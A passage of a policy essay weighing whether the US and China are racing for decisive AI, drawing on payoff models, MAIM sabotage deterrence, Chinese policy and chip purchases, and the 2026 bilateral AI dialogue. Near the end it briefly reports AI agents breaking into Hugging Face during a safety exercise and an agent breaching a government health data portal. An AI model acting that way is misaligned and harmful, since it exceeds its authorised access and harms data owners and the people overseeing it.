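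He thought these errors had done little harm, because Soviet leaders were so afraid of nuclear war and their arms industry paid so little attention to what Americans did. Americans who misjudge China today may not have as much room for error, depending on how far Beijing's choices respond to Washington's.

### A race with two players

The simplest model of an AI race has two governments, and each chooses either to race for a decisive AI system or to hold back. If only one races, it gets the system, but its haste creates a 10 per cent chance of a disaster in which both countries lose 100 points. If both race, each has an even chance of getting the system first, and the chance of disaster rises to 30 per cent. If both hold back, neither gains or loses anything.

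Suppose the United States would gain only 4 points by winning but lose 40 if China won. If China races, the United States can expect 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 40 − 30 = −48 from racing and −40 − 10 = −50 from holding back, so it should race. If China holds back, the United States can expect 4 − 10 = −6 from racing and 0 from holding back, so it should hold back. Whether the United States should race therefore depends on what China will do, which depends on what China values.

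| China's gain if it wins | China's loss if America wins | China's result if America races | China's result if America holds back | China's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | −30 by racing, −50 by holding back | 30 by racing, 0 by holding back | Race, whatever America does |
| 4 | 10 | −33 by racing, −20 by holding back | −6 by racing, 0 by holding back | Hold back, whatever America does |
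| 4 | 40 | −48 by racing, −50 by holding back | −6 by racing, 0 by holding back | Do what America does |

People who describe AI as a race usually have the first row in mind, and if they are right, Washington should race. In the second row, China sees little to win and not much to lose, so Washington should hold back. In the third row, China values the outcomes the same way America does. Both governments would be content to hold back, but each will race if it expects the other to. If American decision-makers wrongly believe that China is racing, they can therefore set off a race that leaves both countries 48 points worse off.

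Washington does not know whether China will race. With these numbers, it should race only if it thinks there is more than a 75 per cent chance that China will. But if an American defeat meant losing 80 points instead of 40, a 21 per cent chance would be enough. People who expect defeat to be catastrophic can therefore recommend racing even if they are fairly sure that China is not, which may be why evidence about China changes so few people's minds.

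The numbers are invented, and real governments choose more than once. In the model, both governments also have the same options and the same estimate of the danger. But a government that expected to copy the winner's system within a year would have a third option. It would have much less to fear from losing and little reason to join a dangerous race.

### The race to win and the threat of sabotage

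American officials have often described winning the AI race as decisive. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an action plan for "winning" it. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, summarises the plan's premise as a belief that whichever country dominates the technology will gain overwhelming economic, military and geopolitical advantages. The article disputes that either the United States or China can achieve such dominance. A columnist at the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, objects that calling AI a race implies a finish line.

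People have also used the race framing in arguments about American policy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies promoted it in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay against AI safety regulation. On the podcast Computer Says Maybe, the researcher Lis Siegel discusses how the framing arose, and the presenter complains that "beat China" persuades Congress to approve almost unlimited military spending on AI.

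This closely resembles the surrogate debate that Hines described, in which people use a claim about a foreign government to support a policy they already want. The claim may still be true. Its critics also have domestic policy preferences, since many of them want the regulation that Andreessen opposes.

The best-known alternative to racing, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), borrows from the Cold War. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They rejected calls for the United States to use superintelligence to seize a "strategic monopoly". They argued that any state that tried this should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, for example with cyberattacks, and that this expectation could deter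 it from trying.

The three modelled the name on MAD and used the same comparison to defend it. They wrote that describing sabotage is no more a call to attack data centres than analysing mutual destruction was a call for nuclear war. But they also suggested ways to turn the situation into "a stable deterrence regime", so the term, like MAD, covers both a condition and a policy of preserving it.

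MAIM depends more than MAD did on the rival's beliefs. A nuclear war would have destroyed Soviet cities whether or not Soviet generals accepted deterrence theory, and satellites could count the missiles that threatened them. To deter an AI project by threatening sabotage, a government has to learn that the project exists, judge that it is close to a decisive capability, and care enough to risk a war over it. Chinese leaders who regarded AI mainly as an industrial technology might not threaten an American project. If Americans sabotaged a Chinese data centre, those leaders could easily take it for an attack on their economy. Western theorists of limited nuclear war had the same problem when they expected Moscow to recognise a small strike as a message.

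Chinese official statements about the 2026 talks with Washington discuss incidents, human control and access to the technology, but not this idea. The omission is weak evidence of what officials think. Tsygichko said that Soviet strategists could not easily discuss MAD because officially their country threatened nobody. China's government calls AI the common property of mankind, so it would have similar trouble discussing which foreign data centres it might attack.

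### Speeches, policies and chips

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the ruling committee of the Chinese Communist Party, held a study session on AI. According to the official summary, Xi Jinping called for self-reliance, a strong emphasis on applications and a national effort to overcome weaknesses in advanced chips and basic software. He acknowledged that China was behind in some respects and spoke of gaining the initiative and winning an advantage. He also said that AI brought unprecedented risks and should be a public good for the whole world.

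This language is competitive, but it does not describe a contest that ends when someone reaches a particular capability. The summary was edited for publication, so it is less informative than the private remarks Cameron found in the 1987 Politburo notes.

Xi's speeches to foreign audiences are a poorer guide to strategy. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that in July 2026 he told a conference in Shanghai that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country". He warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices", and at a later summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies he proposed an open-source AI community. Such offers appeal to countries that cannot afford American systems. They also serve Chinese interests, as Soviet calls for disarmament served Moscow's, although Xi may believe in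 them.

Commentators in Chinese state media use the word "race" more freely. According to Asia Times (2026), they said that Washington wanted a summit on AI because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand in the global AI race. Their main evidence was that China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the global South. The commentators may have been flattering their own government, but they had a different goal in mind from Americans who worry about superintelligence, few of whom would measure the race by partnerships.

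Chinese industrial policy gives firmer evidence of priorities. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" policy, which aims to bring AI into scientific research, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. It set adoption targets for new AI devices and agents of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. A government that expected a decisive breakthrough within a few years would have little reason to measure success by adoption in 2030.

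That inference is limited because the policy is a public instruction to ministries and provinces, and a secret programme would not appear in it. Moscow, after all, built shelters and planned offensives at the same time. Published budgets are also weak evidence of what the Chinese or American government believes. In January 2025 the Chinese state created a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan, or roughly 8 billion dollars. That month, OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend up to 500 billion dollars on American data centres. But local governments and state banks also pay for Chinese AI, and the American figure was a company's ambition.

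Beijing's approach to chips is the most revealing evidence, but it is ambiguous. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said there had been "a paucity of orders" from China for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could buy under licence. He thought the Chinese wanted to build their own supply and were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government that believed it was in a short race to a decisive system would presumably buy every good chip it could get, whereas one that expected decades of competition might accept a delay to give its own chipmakers customers.

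There are more ordinary explanations. Beijing may distrust American hardware or expect Washington to cut off supplies. Chinese companies had also been renting computing power in foreign data centres, a practice the Commerce Department restricted in the week that Bessent spoke. Bessent also had reason to describe American controls as successful, but Chinese commentators said in Asia Times that further restrictions would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. If they are right, American policy affects what China builds, whereas Hines thought it hardly affected what the Soviet Union built.

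### Diffusion and general AI

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, is the most prominent critic of the race framing. His paper *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The AI Plus policy and the emphasis on applications at the Politburo session support his reading. In a 2025 study, Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wrote that the Chinese government tightened its control over AI when it felt confident and loosened it when it worried about the economy or about falling behind.

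Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the paper that Transformer's article is based on, so the two should not count as independent support for the same view.

William Hannas and his colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington read the Chinese record differently. In *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025), they found that many leading Chinese scientists doubted that larger language models alone would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). These scientists were still pursuing AGI by other routes, including research modelled on the brain and systems that learn by acting in the physical world. In a study of Wuhan the same year, Hannas and his colleagues argued that the city's effort to put AI into its industries and services was also a way of developing AGI.

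If Hannas and his colleagues are right about Wuhan, industrial use and general AI can be parts of the same effort. A programme to install AI in factories might have only that purpose, or its planners might also expect the AI to learn things in factories that it cannot learn from text. An American who counts only large training runs would then miss part of the Chinese effort. But the researchers rely heavily on scientists' papers and statements by local officials, who tend to promise whatever might attract funding, as Soviet missile designers did.

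Translation adds to the uncertainty. In April 2023 a Politburo meeting called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Many Americans translated this as "artificial general intelligence", but the phrase can also mean "general-purpose AI". An American might therefore read a Chinese official's reference to chatbots as a plan for a machine that surpasses people.

Chinese company leaders have been less ambiguous. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's goal was AGI and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a shortage of money. In 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, went further and described AGI as a step toward artificial superintelligence. Such statements help attract staff and investors, as they do in California, but Alibaba also promised to spend 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years.

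Some people in China clearly know the Western idea of a race to AGI and seem to believe much of it, but this does not show that Xi does. An American who quoted only Liang, or only the AI Plus policy, would repeat the error that Hines found in analysts who could not accept that both Grechko and Keldysh were part of the Soviet leadership. Hannas's researchers have described the scientists, while Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument relies on national strategy, so the two sets of evidence also come from different people.

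Chinese scholars who write about foreign policy often acknowledge competition without describing it as a race to a single prize. In TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University commented on the planned talks with Washington in May 2026. He said that the two countries were in competition, but he expected them to exchange experience on matters such as youth employment. He suggested keeping chip exports out of the talks to improve the atmosphere. Sun was speaking to a foreign news agency, and his advice would also have made it easier for Beijing to present the talks as a sign of good relations. Still, his interest in discussing youth employment suggests that he did not think one side was about to win everything.

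### A dialogue with two names

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but little further cooperation followed. When President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to start a new dialogue. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the foreign ministry as saying that the "two leading AI powers" should develop and govern the technology together. The two governments also promised "strategic stability" at the summit. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) compared their accounts and concluded that they meant different things by the phrase, as Soviet and American negotiators had in the 1980s.

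By September they did not agree on what to call the technology either. On 22 September Trump announced that his administration would call AI "super intelligence", or SI. Xi then came to Washington, and the two governments agreed to continue the talks and set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it.

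The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI* noted that Chinese officials would not confirm this. They did not deny it either. In Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), a spokesperson said that China attached importance to the American position and respected Washington's choice of words.

| | American account | Chinese account |
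|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | Intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| First round of the new dialogue | November 2026 | September 2026, during trade talks |
| Agreement on the term | Both leaders agreed to "super intelligence" | China "respects" the American choice |

VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* uses the American name, and Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* uses the Chinese one. The Yeni Şafak article also reports that the US administration described the November meeting as the first. But China's commerce ministry had already announced a first dialogue two days before the summit statements, as part of the trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's bulletin on the agreement, *Urgent* (2026), accordingly calls the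 November meeting "the next round".

Trump uses "superintelligence" for AI in general, not only for systems that surpass people. A Chinese diplomat who kept saying "artificial intelligence" was using the ordinary name, so the evidence does not show that Beijing had rejected the idea of superintelligence. The episode does show that Beijing was willing to let an American claim about Xi stand without endorsing it. A historian who had only the White House text would think the two leaders had agreed on more than they had.

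The agreement had few details. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the White House announcement, points out that it gave no starting date for the warning channel and did not define an incident or specify what information each side would share. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident had to be before one warned the other.

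Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes a November speech in which Bessent said that the United States and China were setting up the AI dialogue, and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, gives the date of the next round as 27 November and says that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first.

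Relations did not noticeably improve in the meantime. When the United States and nine other countries signed an agreement on AI supply chains, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether it would affect the next summit. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied that AI was the common wealth of all mankind and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles. China News Service reported her answer in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (曾, 2026).

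Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should take part in any military decision involving AI, and that AI should not launch major military action on its own. The Chinese wording quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) is more general. According to Xinhua, Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". Xi had already agreed with President Joe Biden in 2024 that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the broader promise Bessent described is plausible. But the evidence for it is mainly his own account, and he presented the promise as one of the trip's major achievements.

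Both governments seem to fear some of the same accidents. They could share these fears even if they disagreed completely about what AI is worth, because the payoff example treats the harm from a disaster separately from the value of winning. Bessent made almost the same distinction when he told CNBC that the promise about military decisions had nothing to do with competition. In the same interview, he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

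### What China did with nuclear weapons

Chinese nuclear policy is a closer precedent than Soviet policy because it involves the same party and many of the same institutions. China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964, immediately promised never to use one first, and then built few of them. For much of the 1980s and 1990s it had about 20 missiles that could reach the whole United States, while each superpower had thousands of warheads.

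In *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (2015), Fiona Cunningham, who criticised Green's book, and the political scientist Taylor Fravel described this policy as keeping a force meant to survive an attack and do unacceptable damage in return, without trying to match the other side's numbers. This force is closer to the second arsenal in the example of countries A and B than anything McNamara or Brezhnev built. China had acted on much of Western deterrence theory, at least in the size of its force, while its government condemned American nuclear policy as blackmail.

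In *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* (2016), edited by Li Bin and Tong Zhao, Chinese specialists explained how their colleagues reason. Li argued that Americans usually begin with an enemy and the threat it poses, whereas Chinese experts think about a broader set of security challenges, including falling behind in technology. The Chinese word for deterrence, *weishe*, can also include forcing someone to act, so a Chinese reader may find the word more threatening than an American expects. Soviet translators had caused a similar misunderstanding by translating "deterrence" as *ustrashenie*.

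Li's point about technology applies to AI. A country afraid of backwardness will study whatever its rivals are building, even if it has no plan to use the result. China developed and tested a neutron bomb in the 1980s but, as far as outsiders know, never deployed it. Chinese laboratories that follow American work on advanced models might be doing the same on a larger scale. An American who saw only the research could think China was trying to win a race when it only wanted to keep up.

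Cunningham and Fravel's later article, *Dangerous Confidence?* (2019), drew on Chinese writings and interviews with Chinese experts. Like the Soviet officers, these experts doubted that anyone could control a nuclear war once it began. But they were fairly confident that a conventional war with the United States would not become nuclear. Cunningham and Fravel thought this confidence dangerous, because American planners were less sure. Here the two sides knew each other's weapons quite well but disagreed about which step would lead to disaster.

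China's recent nuclear build-up is also a reason not to rely on this precedent. In 2021 researchers found about 300 new missile silos in satellite photographs of the Chinese desert, and the Pentagon estimates that China's arsenal grew from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024. China may be adding warheads so that enough would survive an American attack and get through American defences, in which case its doctrine has changed less than its arsenal. Its aims may also have changed. Anyone who predicted the size of the force from the writings of 2015 would have been badly wrong, as were the analysts who quoted old Soviet textbooks.

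### Where the Soviet comparison fails

Outsiders can learn far more about Chinese AI than they could about Soviet missiles. Chinese researchers read American papers as soon as they appear, publish many of their own in English and release models that anyone can download. There is little doubt that China knows the Western argument about a race, whereas historians had to work out from interviews and old journals what Soviet officers had read. But this openness ends well below the Politburo. Nobody has interviewed Politburo members about how much they value AGI, and Soviet officers began to talk freely only when their state was collapsing.

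Companies also have a larger role now. Soviet factories influenced which missiles Moscow bought but had no power to launch them. In 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during what was supposed to be a safety exercise, and Australia reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA describes both cases as the kind of incident that the new channel might cover. No government had ordered either incident, so a model whose only players are America and China cannot represent them. Such a model also leaves out a company that races for its own reasons while its government worries about employment.

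Finally, Beijing might race to build the most capable AI without believing that the first country to get it will control the future. It might want economic growth, military strength or prestige, or to avoid depending on Americans. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, suggested at a panel discussion reported by VOA that China is racing because it is close enough to the United States to believe that it can catch up. Danilevich gave a similar explanation for some of the Soviet build-up, which he said had continued while the General Staff believed it was behind.

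Washington would face much the same Chinese models whether China wanted economic growth or a decisive advantage over its rivals, but the motive would affect Washington's chances of slowing their development. A government that wanted growth might accept limits on the most dangerous systems if it could keep selling the rest. A government that expected a decisive advantage would not accept those limits, and it would probably concentrate its best chips in a few very large projects, even if ordinary companies had to go without. The AI Plus policy suggests that China wants growth, since widespread use requires many of those chips to run models for customers. How China divides its chips between large projects and customer use is therefore better evidence of its motive than how its diplomats describe AI, though much of that information belongs to companies that have no reason to publish it.
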